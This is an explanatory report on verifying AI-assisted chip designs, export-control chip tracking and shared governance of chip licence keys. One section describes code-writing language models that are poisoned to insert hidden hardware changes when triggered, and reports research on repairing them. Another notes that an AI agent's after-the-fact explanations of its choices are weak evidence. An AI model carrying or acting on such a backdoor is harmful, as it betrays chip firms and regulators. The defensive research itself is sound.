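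Chip designers depend on synthesis software much as programmers depend on compilers. In *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down*, Somlo (2023) lists three main threats to hardware: a malicious toolchain that produces a bad design from clean code, a malicious factory, and accidental or intentional defects in the design itself.

The best-known reply uses a second, independently made tool. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out the procedure:

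1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler and compile it with a different compiler that you trust.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 will probably differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers seldom translate code identically. But it should behave the same way, so its output in step 2 should be identical to the suspect compiler. If it is, the source code accurately describes that compiler, and reading the code is worthwhile again. The dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) adds a formal proof and applies the method to GCC, a widely used compiler.

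An assessor can rarely apply this procedure to commercial chip-design software, because it requires the tool's source code. Somlo (2019), in *Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform*, describes that code as challenging to obtain for proprietary tools. Somlo instead built a computer whose entire hardware description and software come from open sources, and which can run the tools that rebuild them. Somlo (2019), in *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer*, explains that the processor sits on a reprogrammable chip partly because the factory cannot predict where on such a chip the sensitive circuits will end up. The version shown in 2023 ran at 50 megahertz with 512 megabytes of memory, which is enough to demonstrate the principle but far too little to design a chip like the H100.

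An equivalence checker from one company can compare the RTL code with the netlist produced by another company's synthesis program. This is more practical than comparing the netlists from two synthesis programs bit for bit, because they will differ even when the RTL code is the same. A hidden change would get past the equivalence checker only if the checker were corrupt or had a flaw that made it miss the change. If the chip firm handed over the files, the regulator could run this check itself. The regulator should make sure that the two companies' products do not share underlying code.

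Neither approach works on a language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is no source code to recompile. Rebuilding the model would mean repeating the training, usually on data that its maker keeps private. But people and other programs can examine the RTL code that a model writes, because it is text.

### What a Trojan detector's score means

Many researchers have trained AI systems to find hardware Trojans in design files. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which works on RTL code, reports some of the best results. The researchers started with about 4,000 sound designs and had GPT-4.1 make altered versions, giving them more than 17,000. The alterations changed what a circuit did, leaked information, stopped the circuit working or slowed it down. A language model trained on RTL code then converted each module and each line into a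 list of numbers, from which a second program learned to tell sound code from altered code.

The team reports an F1 score of 0.99 for modules. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of altered modules that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score for single lines is 0.92 to 0.93, which is the average of 0.96 for sound lines and 0.88 to 0.89 for altered ones. The score for altered lines matters more to an assessor.

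Those scores come from a collection in which about 80% of the modules were altered. A detector that flagged every module there would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89. In a real chip, a much smaller share of the modules would be altered. Suppose a chip's code has 10,000 sound modules and one altered module, and a detector flags the altered one along with 1% of the sound ones. The assessor then gets about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so precision is about 1% and the F1 score is 0.02.

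TrojanLoC would probably do worse than that. Its rounded results imply that it flagged roughly 4% of the sound modules in its test, which would mean about 400 false alarms on the same chip. This is still useful, because engineers could carefully read 400 modules but not 10,000. The team makes a similar argument about lines, reporting that the altered ones consistently ranked among the 3% to 5% most suspicious. In a design with a million lines, that leaves 30,000 to 50,000 to read. But an assessor cannot assume a module is safe just because the detector did not flag it.

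Detectors also do much worse on circuits unlike those they trained on. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, tested this with 16 netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. The collection includes several altered versions of the same original circuit, so a detector may train on one version and then face its near-twin in the test. The team kept everything else the same and changed only which circuits the detector had seen. One common type of detector had these F1 scores:

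| What the detector saw in training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Other gates from the same netlists | 0.91 |
| Other versions of the same circuit, but not the tested netlist | 0.64 |
| No version of the tested circuit | 0.46 |

In the last case, it found only 39% of the Trojan gates. The study covers just five original circuits, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) found an even larger drop with a simpler detector, which had an F1 score of 0.06 across unfamiliar circuits. TrojanLoC's collection also contains several versions of each design, so its scores could be too high if related versions appeared in both training and testing. A new AI chip with a new licence circuit would be very different from the circuits these detectors were trained on.

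### Repairing a poisoned model

Chip firms that want to keep their designs private may run a code-writing model on their own computers, often one that an outsider has adapted for RTL code. Someone can poison a model by tampering with its training data, so that it inserts hidden changes in response to particular prompts but otherwise behaves normally.

Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, try to repair such models without knowing what triggers the bad behaviour. They train a small "teacher" model on 5,000 trusted pairs of specifications and RTL code, then use it to guide further training of the suspect model on trusted code. The suspect model learns to reproduce the code while keeping its probabilities for each next piece of text, and its internal representations of the text, close to the teacher's. The repair changes only a small set of added parameters, so it takes much less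 computation than training a new model.

The researchers tested this on models they had poisoned, using 100 prompts meant to trigger the bad behaviour. For the main model, the share of malicious outputs fell from 91% to 16%. Further training on trusted code without a teacher only reduced it to 30%. The best variant reached 9%. Another language model judged which outputs were malicious, and human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its decisions.

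A 9% rate is too high for a licence circuit. If outputs were independent, a firm that used ten triggering prompts would have a 61% chance of getting at least one altered module. The repaired model was also not very good at design, and its best version solved 47% of the problems on a standard test of RTL code. Repair may be a sensible precaution for a firm that has to use a model of unknown origin, but the firm still needs to check the code as if the model were poisoned.

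### AI as a checker

AI could also make designs easier to trust than they were when people did all the work. The most promising way is to have AI write proofs that a simple program can check. If the program accepts a proof, it does not matter whether the AI that wrote it was error-prone, poisoned or deceptive.

Cao and colleagues built a system, TheoremV, that proves that RTL code behaves the same as a separately written reference model. It uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs with a small core program that checks every step. The hard part is that a circuit and its reference can work very differently. A circuit for dividing numbers may produce a few digits of the answer per clock tick, while the reference divides in one operation. TheoremV's AI agents bridge the gap by inventing models in between:

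1. The first describes the circuit's digit-by-digit method with ordinary whole numbers.
2. The second states the exact answer that the international standard for such arithmetic requires.
3. The agents test these models on random inputs and correct them. For one circuit, a million tests revealed four errors in the agents' own draft.
4. Other agents prove that the circuit matches the first model, that the first matches the second, and that the reference matches the second as well. Together, these proofs show that the circuit and the reference agree for every input.

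The team tested TheoremV on arithmetic circuits that had already been manufactured, including the matrix unit of an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. A commercial tool that compares circuits with reference models checked the floating-point adder in 25 seconds, but it failed to finish within 24 hours on the multiplier, the divider, a combined multiply-and-add circuit and the matrix unit. TheoremV proved all of them correct, taking between 7 and 30 hours. The longest proof has 170,923 lines, which would be impractical to write by hand. TheoremV also found a real bug in PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, where one instruction could wrongly set a stored value to zero.

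These results are far ahead of earlier work such as *Rtl2lean* (2026), which produced 403 checked theorems on six designs. Its translation software could not handle the circuits that Cao and colleagues chose. However, TheoremV handles only circuits with a single clock, and an AI chip probably has several. Lean also checks a translation of the RTL code rather than the code itself, and the team tested its translation software but did not prove it correct. *CktFormalizer* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in a system that translates from Lean to circuit code.

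AI can also help find weaknesses in ordinary tests. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specification and a recording of every signal in the simulations that had passed, but not the RTL code. It identified the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs that the tests had missed. It then wrote properties from these findings, and a model checker confirmed 41 of the bugs. When given only the specification and the signal names, Claude caught 11.

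More than half of the properties the model wrote were false alarms. The researchers could filter these out because they had the original, correct design, but on a real project an engineer would have to judge each one. The bugs the model missed included one in which a random-number generator never raised its most serious alert, and the researchers note that a missing event is harder to notice than a wrong value. An off-switch's failure to act is also a missing event, so a regulator should not rely on this method alone to find it.

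*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes the idea of proof much further. It defines provably compliant hardware as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One example is an AI chip that refuses to run any program without a proof that the program obeys the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a very intelligent AI cannot prove something false, and that checking a proof is reliable and takes little computation. People could then let an untrusted AI design the chip and write the proof, as long as people kept control of the specification.

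Progress since 2023 supports part of this argument. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and AI now does both for some circuits of realistic size. Writing the specification has not become easier to the same degree, and the toy chip shows that even with a two-bit register and a one-sentence rule, a flawless proof can establish the wrong property. Tegmark and Omohundro are also too confident when they call violations physically impossible, because a proof covers a mathematical model of the circuit and a factory can make something different. For the logic of a small licence circuit, though, a checked proof of properties that people wrote would be better evidence than an engineer's signature, even if AI wrote everything else.

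No published study appears to have checked a governance mechanism on a chip that AI helped design. The closest work covers OpenTitan's blocks, arithmetic circuits and small processors. Petrie accepts that outsiders could trust embedded off-switches only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and how the chips get their keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security problems of AI chips severe and unsolved, and says that most high-performance chips seem to reach the market before leading outside experts have tried to break their security. It suggests that disclosing much more of the designs might help.

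A first study could use one of Petrie's small security blocks instead of a whole AI chip. One team could have an agent write the block, a second could write the properties from the specification without seeing the code, and a third could insert known faults and count how many each check found.

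## Getting distrustful parties to accept the design and the finished chip

A proof that a licence circuit obeys its rule convinces only people who believe the factory built the chip from the proved design. A government can check this by sending its own engineers into a domestic chip firm. A foreign buyer usually cannot, and a rival state may distrust the design documents as much as the chip.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but did not identify a suspect circuit. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025).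 The denial may well have been true, but Chinese buyers had no good way to check it.

Chip-based oversight would make such disputes harder to resolve, because a chip with a licensing mechanism does have a kill switch. The seller would have to persuade the buyer that the switch can disable the chip only under the published conditions and that the chip does not contain another one.

### Three routes to a shared design

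In *Part III* of the flexHEG report series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival states could come to trust a single design for the guarantee processor and its sealed enclosure. The states could examine an existing design, write a new one together, or combine parts that each side has made separately.

Starting from an existing design is quickest. But commercial security features are often tied closely to the maker's other proprietary systems, so other manufacturers would struggle to copy them. Their makers also rush to release chips before competitors, which leaves less time for security testing. Open-source projects avoid many of these problems. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are roots of trust, and seL4, a small operating-system core. Chip firms may resist publishing their own designs. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that thieves have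 reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip firms' intellectual property, so disclosure might harm them less than it seems.

Researchers disagree about how much to publish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties might ideally keep some details of a verification scheme confidential, so that cheaters have to worry about checks they don't know of. Aarne and Petrie want even the factory oversight procedures to be public. They argue that the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out independent critics. For a chip that two rival states must both rely on, their argument seems stronger.

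Reviewers of an open design may still miss a subtle weakness that someone put there on purpose. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A very suspicious state might therefore accept only a new, jointly written design in which the participants justify each choice against the alternatives. This process exposes choices that nobody can justify, and the group can replace them with ones that no major participant objects to. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure needs this process most, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than logic.

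States that cannot work together could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, with every device containing both. The device locks if the two processors' reports disagree, for example if bloc A's reports a total of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and bloc B's reports 12 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A false report caused by a hidden flaw in one processor can't go undetected unless the other processor has a matching flaw. Countries outside both blocs can trust the device too, if they don't think the blocs are colluding. In Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, duplicating the processor raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

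The arrangement has a drawback for a buyer who fears a kill switch, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor disagree. Duplication therefore protects against false reports much better than against sabotage. Both sides must also trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different makers, or having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each bloc good reason to build enclosures its rival cannot open. They would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because bloc A could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict bloc B's chips.

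### The elliptic-curve seeds

Unexplained design choices can cause a lot of trouble, as they did for one cryptographic standard. Many digital signatures depend on elliptic curves, equations with properties that make signatures easy to check and hard to forge. Some curves are weak, so everyone who uses a standard curve relies on whoever chose it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST published several curves in 2000. To set part of each curve's equation, the designers ran a number called a seed through a hash function, a calculation that scrambles its input and is very hard to reverse.

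This procedure was meant to show that nobody had picked a convenient curve and worked backwards. But someone could still have tried a huge number of seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds with no explanation. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke sentence saying that he and a colleague deserved a raise, then forgotten the wording.

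The curves went on to protect much of the web, as Valsorda noted in 2023 when announcing a reward for the answer. Most practitioners were not seriously worried about them, but Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust".

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found the origin of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which the NSA's engineers had started from the computer's clock, so the story about the joke was wrong. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduces the seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

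This leaves very little room for a hidden choice. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each run, it had about a billion options:

63,000,000 × 16 ≈ 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 2<sup>30</sup>

The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical small class of weak curves, but it assumed 2<sup>70</sup> options, about a trillion times as many. The discovery therefore rules their method out.

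The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the engineers skipped the others. Valsorda's estimate allows for this by counting 16 candidates per run. A reviewer can therefore tolerate an unexplained choice if there were too few alternatives for anyone to have exploited it.

### Justifying a choice that an AI made

Aarne and Petrie's rule assumes that someone can say why the designers made each choice. If an AI agent wrote the circuit, its operators may not know. The agent can give a fluent reason for every line, but a reason written afterwards is poor evidence of how the line came about. People's explanations can fail in the same way, as the story about the joke shows. Reviewers can still test either kind of explanation, for example by checking whether the chosen circuit is smaller than the alternatives, as claimed.

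Reviewers should ask for explanations only of design choices that no proof covers, such as a constant in a cryptographic circuit or the position of a security block. If an odd-looking adder has passed equivalence checking, its logic needs no explanation, but the check would not show whether the adder's power use leaks a secret key.

For these choices, the parties could limit the designer's freedom in advance, as the clock and the random number generator turned out to have done for the curves. If a firm privately runs an agent 1,000 times and submits the version it likes best, it has 1,000 options, or about 2<sup>10</sup>. Doing this separately for seven parts of the design gives it 1,000<sup>7</sup> combinations, or about 2<sup>70</sup>. The firm would have only one option if both parties first agreed on the model, instructions, settings and a random seed that each had contributed to. The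 other party could then repeat the run and compare the results.

Repeating a run is often difficult, as the San Diego tests of AlphaChip showed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises a similar problem with ordinary design software, which may not produce the same layout twice and can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on one design. A rerun also would not expose a poisoned model, because the model would make the same hidden change every time. Where a rerun is impractical or the model is suspect, it is safer to let the other party's engineers or tools make the choice, or to agree on the simplest option that works.

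A suspicious state could also use its own AI models to look for the reasons behind a rival's design choices. A Claude model found an explanation for the seeds that people had failed to find for about 25 years. That was a favourable case, because the seeds had a simple origin that anyone could confirm by running a short program. Many layout decisions probably have no origin that simple.

### Comparing the chip with its design

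Once the parties accept a design, they need evidence that the factory built it. Laboratories can take a chip apart and compare images of it with the layout file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four chips that Moos had designed. They could not alter finished chips, so one group changed the design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch between file and chip. That group added or replaced ten standard cells per chip, a total of 40 out of about 3.4 million. The other group did not know what to look for or where, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

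The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the underside of each chip, then photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined thousands of images and aligned them with the layout file. It then cropped the image of each cell and compared it with a reference image of the cell that the file lists for that position.

| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
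|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by eye. Dirt often caused problems. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. All three missed changes were on that chip, which suggests that changes may be harder to detect on AI chips, whose features are even smaller.

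Better software helps to some extent. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images with a method that missed none of the changes, but they found that some cells with different functions look alike in such images. They recommend that designers identify these cells in advance and leave them out of high-security chips, which they expect to have little effect on area or speed. The parties should settle design rules like this one before any AI tool starts work.

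Imaging a whole H100 AI chip this way would take one microscope around three and a half years at the same pace, because the chip measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area imaged on the 28-nanometre chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using many microscopes, with a separate copy of the chip for each layer, or scanning only certain parts, such as the security module. But an inspector who scans only the module could be looking at a decoy, so the inspector also has to trace the connections that let the module control the rest of the chip. Puschner and colleagues' images do not cover the upper layers of wiring, where many of those connections run.

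Even a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design file. Both imaging studies assume that the design firm is honest and that its software is sound, so neither method would detect a second kill switch that was already in the design.

### How many chips to inspect

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. X-ray methods can leave chips intact, but Dorschel and colleagues say these either need a particle accelerator or have limited resolution.

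Suppose someone has altered 1% of the chips in a very large delivery. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that 300 of them are all sound is

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049

An inspection of 300 chips would miss every altered chip about 5% of the time. At $30,000 per chip, the sample would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion price of 100,000 chips. Imaging one square millimetre of each sampled chip at the pace for 28-nanometre chips would take ten microscopes about 45 days.

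This calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only 70%, the chance of missing the problem would rise to 0.993<sup>300</sup>, or about 12%, and they would need 427 chips to bring it back to 5%. Examining more chips helps only if the failures to recognise an alteration are independent, and inspectors will miss an alteration that the microscope cannot show on every chip they examine.

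The right sample size also depends on what the attacker wants. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one device in 1,000 and imaging some or all of those. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. Someone who wanted to break limits on AI training would need many altered chips, so that chance of selection would be a serious deterrent. But an attacker might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful AI model, and a single device would escape selection 99.9% of the time.

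Aarne and Petrie therefore treat sampling as one of several safeguards. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factory, and its machines might be unable to make any other design without authorisation. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, with chips assigned to laboratories at random. Customers would also receive a random mix of devices, so an attacker who corrupted one batch could not simply buy it. The weak point is the random selection, which neither the seller nor the buyer should control alone.

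### Obstacles to confidence in chip security

A chip can match an honest design and still be easy to break into. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six obstacles to confidence in the security features of AI chips:

| Obstacle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Some products have improved, and iPhones are now much harder to unlock. |
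| Poor security practices | Chip firms rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and Nvidia's AI chips lack a region reserved for security. |
| Conflict between performance and security | Extra protection can slow a chip or delay its release, and both cost the maker sales. |
| Untrusted supply chain | The designer or manufacturer may be on the other side of the agreement. |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network, and can attack the chip there. |
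| Little scope for repair | Firms can often update firmware but not circuits. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. |

The paper treats the track record and the poor practices as current or historical problems, and the other four as inherent. AI-assisted design could ease the conflict between performance and security if firms used the time they saved for testing, though competition gives them a reason to release the chip sooner. Reserving a region of the chip for security would make the critical circuits simpler to check, and many of the specialists interviewed for the paper favoured it. But one of them said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every such module they had obtained.

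The last obstacle makes early mistakes hard to correct. If two states discovered a flaw in a shared licence circuit after installing it in millions of chips, they would have to replace the chips, tolerate the flaw or find another way to check compliance.

### Sharing control of keys and rules

Good circuits don't help much if one side can change the firmware whenever it likes. A chip's designer normally holds the key that authorises updates, and a state that distrusts the designer would want a secure way to revoke that key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests that the parties create the approved firmware fingerprint together, so that neither has to accept the designer's version.

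Aarne and Petrie would divide this authority among a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. Each device would receive the approvers' public keys during assembly, so inspectors would have to watch that step too. A new rule would need every approver's signature and would expire after a period such as three months. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the old rule.

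With five approvers, a new rule needs five signatures and an extension needs three. One state can therefore block a change but cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With two approvers, a majority means both, so either could lock every device by refusing to extend the rule. Two rival states should probably let either one extend the existing rule alone.

Unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it is slow, and the state least worried about a risk can block any rule against it. Voting would be faster. If a rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, since the others might otherwise pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country.

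Operating licences raise the opposite problem, because the buyer is at risk if a signature is withheld. Petrie's firmware scheme would require several regulators to sign each permit, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that a treaty could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states. A Chinese data centre could then keep running on a Chinese signature, and nobody could disable it unless all those states refused to sign. This would address much of the suspicion China voiced in 2025, but it would also make the licence useless for enforcing US export controls against China. A government therefore has to decide which purpose the licence will serve before it distributes the keys.

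The parties can also compromise by giving up some enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a scheme in which a few of the owner's chips issue the licences while the other side monitors all communication with them, so it learns about every licence but cannot refuse one. Aarne and Petrie would let small groups of chips with slow outside connections run any program, whatever the current rules, so that a dispute between approvers could not stop all computing. If the parties cannot agree even on such a compromise, they can rely less on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that greater access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready.

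## Verifying where delivered chips are

Location verification means establishing roughly where a chip is after it has been sold. Inspectors can't learn this by taking apart a sample of 300 chips, which doesn't show where the rest of the delivery went. Location verification is closer to wide use than any other mechanism that relies on the chip itself. It can run on chips that data centres already own, Nvidia has announced that some customers must use a form of it, and the US Congress is close to making some form of it compulsory.

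The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling continues. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026), an interview with a co-author of CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The real number could be quite different, because researchers must extrapolate from schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

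Chips are easy to lose track of because their designers often don't sell them directly to the user. A chip may first pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for a reseller's later sales unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for catching diversion, but it has a fairly small budget and outdated technology.

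### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method times how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping". *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged that software alone could do this at low cost. The method has five steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
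2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all of the circles that these distances define.

The random number makes old replies useless, and the signature shows which chip replied. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, pings already help check that data stays in a particular country. The difficulty is knowing whether a reply is genuine, but Scott Best of the chip company Rambus thinks authenticated connections can solve this.

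Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply after 12 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = (12 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,200 km

The chip cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan, the Chinese island to its south, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A cautious regulator could assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The limit would then be 1,800 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

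A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign. If a chip next door to the Singapore server took 25 milliseconds to reply, the reply would prove only that the chip was within 2,500 kilometres, an area that includes Hainan. Because congestion can only add delay, the server can send several pings and keep the fastest reply, but this doesn't remove the delay from a long cable route or a slow signature.

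Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, which makes the method weak near borders. A server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from China, could rule China out only if the reply came within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign. IAPS acknowledges that the method is much less precise than GPS, but thinks it is precise enough for export controls and harder to fake than GPS. That seems right for Malaysia or the Gulf states, but verifying the location of a data centre near the Chinese border would require other evidence.

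A smuggled chip may also stop responding. The regulator then knows that the chip is silent but not where it is, and can't distinguish it from a chip that has broken down or has no outside connection. Suppose that on a given day 2,000 of 100,000 chips are silent for innocent reasons and another 200 are silent because smugglers have taken them. Only one in 11 silent chips would be smuggled, so the regulator would have to ask owners to account for all 2,200. That is still far easier than checking 100,000.

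Avellar and Grunewald add that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, before anyone installs the chip. In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described, pings could not have tracked the 2,400 chips on their way to the local data centre. Pings might have raised an alarm soon after the chips left the data centre for China, because all the chips would have stopped responding at once.

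### Keys and fingerprints

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes how a small team of data-centre security experts got the method working on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. They built the prototype in a few weeks using only publicly available software. The foundation, which supports the bill, concludes that Nvidia chips already abroad could in principle be located too. The demonstration is good evidence that the method needs no new circuits, but it doesn't show that the method would work across 100,000 chips in dozens of countries or against an owner trying to fake a chip's location.

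The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, a decoy in an approved country could sign the replies while the real chip was elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, worry that a physical attack could extract it. They propose identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy out of the chip as a string of digits.

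Their program makes different sections of a chip race to add one to a shared counter. Each section records the number it finds, and these numbers show the order in which the sections arrived. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The program also takes a seed, a number that determines which parts of each section participate and how long they wait, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer or regulator would record fingerprints for many seeds before sale. Later, a landmark would send a seed it had never used and compare the chip's answer with the record.

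Two readings from one chip are seldom identical, so the comparison measures how far apart they are:

distance = |*a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*a*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>| + …

Suppose the record for chip A is (4, 1, 3, 2), the record for chip B is (1, 4, 2, 3), and a new reading is (4, 2, 3, 1). The reading's distance from A is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and its distance from B is 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8, so it almost certainly came from A.

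Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented from a cloud company, using two seeds and ten runs per seed. They used eight of every ten runs as the chip's record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a margin of error that reaches down to 98.5%. But 24 chips are too few to show how often two chips out of 100,000 would look alike. The team also has not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

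Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a landmark has to subtract that time to calculate the distance. An uncertainty of 1% in the running time, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance uncertain by 2,900 kilometres, so for now the method is better at identifying a chip than at locating one. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that nobody should be able to shorten it.

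A daily check for three years would use about 1,100 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording them would occupy each chip for about seven hours before sale, which is tolerable for a chip that costs $30,000. The records would have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could answer the checks in the chip's place.

### Pings or inspectors

The most thorough comparison of methods is in CSET's September 2026 report. CSET assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS, for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

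Avellar and Grunewald rated many of the same methods for export enforcement. Their ratings mostly agree with CSET's findings:

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, according to Avellar and Grunewald | CSET's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | High | Not invasive | Meets all four criteria |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Meet all four criteria |
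| Asking owners to send back randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Mail-in inspections fall short on security |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | Fall short on security |

The main disagreement is over mailed chips. An owner who mails in a chip at short notice shows that they could still get hold of it, but not where it was the week before. CSET's stricter judgment therefore seems better for a regulator who needs to know the location. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for pings deserves some caution because IAPS, which first published their paper, had proposed the method two years earlier, so CSET's agreement on pings carries more weight.

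CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Pings also scale better, since adding a chip to the system costs much less than sending someone to look at it. But simulations can't establish how many smugglers would evade the pings, and Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner that the exact deterrent effect is unknowable.

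The cost seems manageable. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and Ansari reports that the estimate assumed several dozen landmark servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Part of the difference is probably that CSET also wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious results, and sending people to data centres costs more than running servers.

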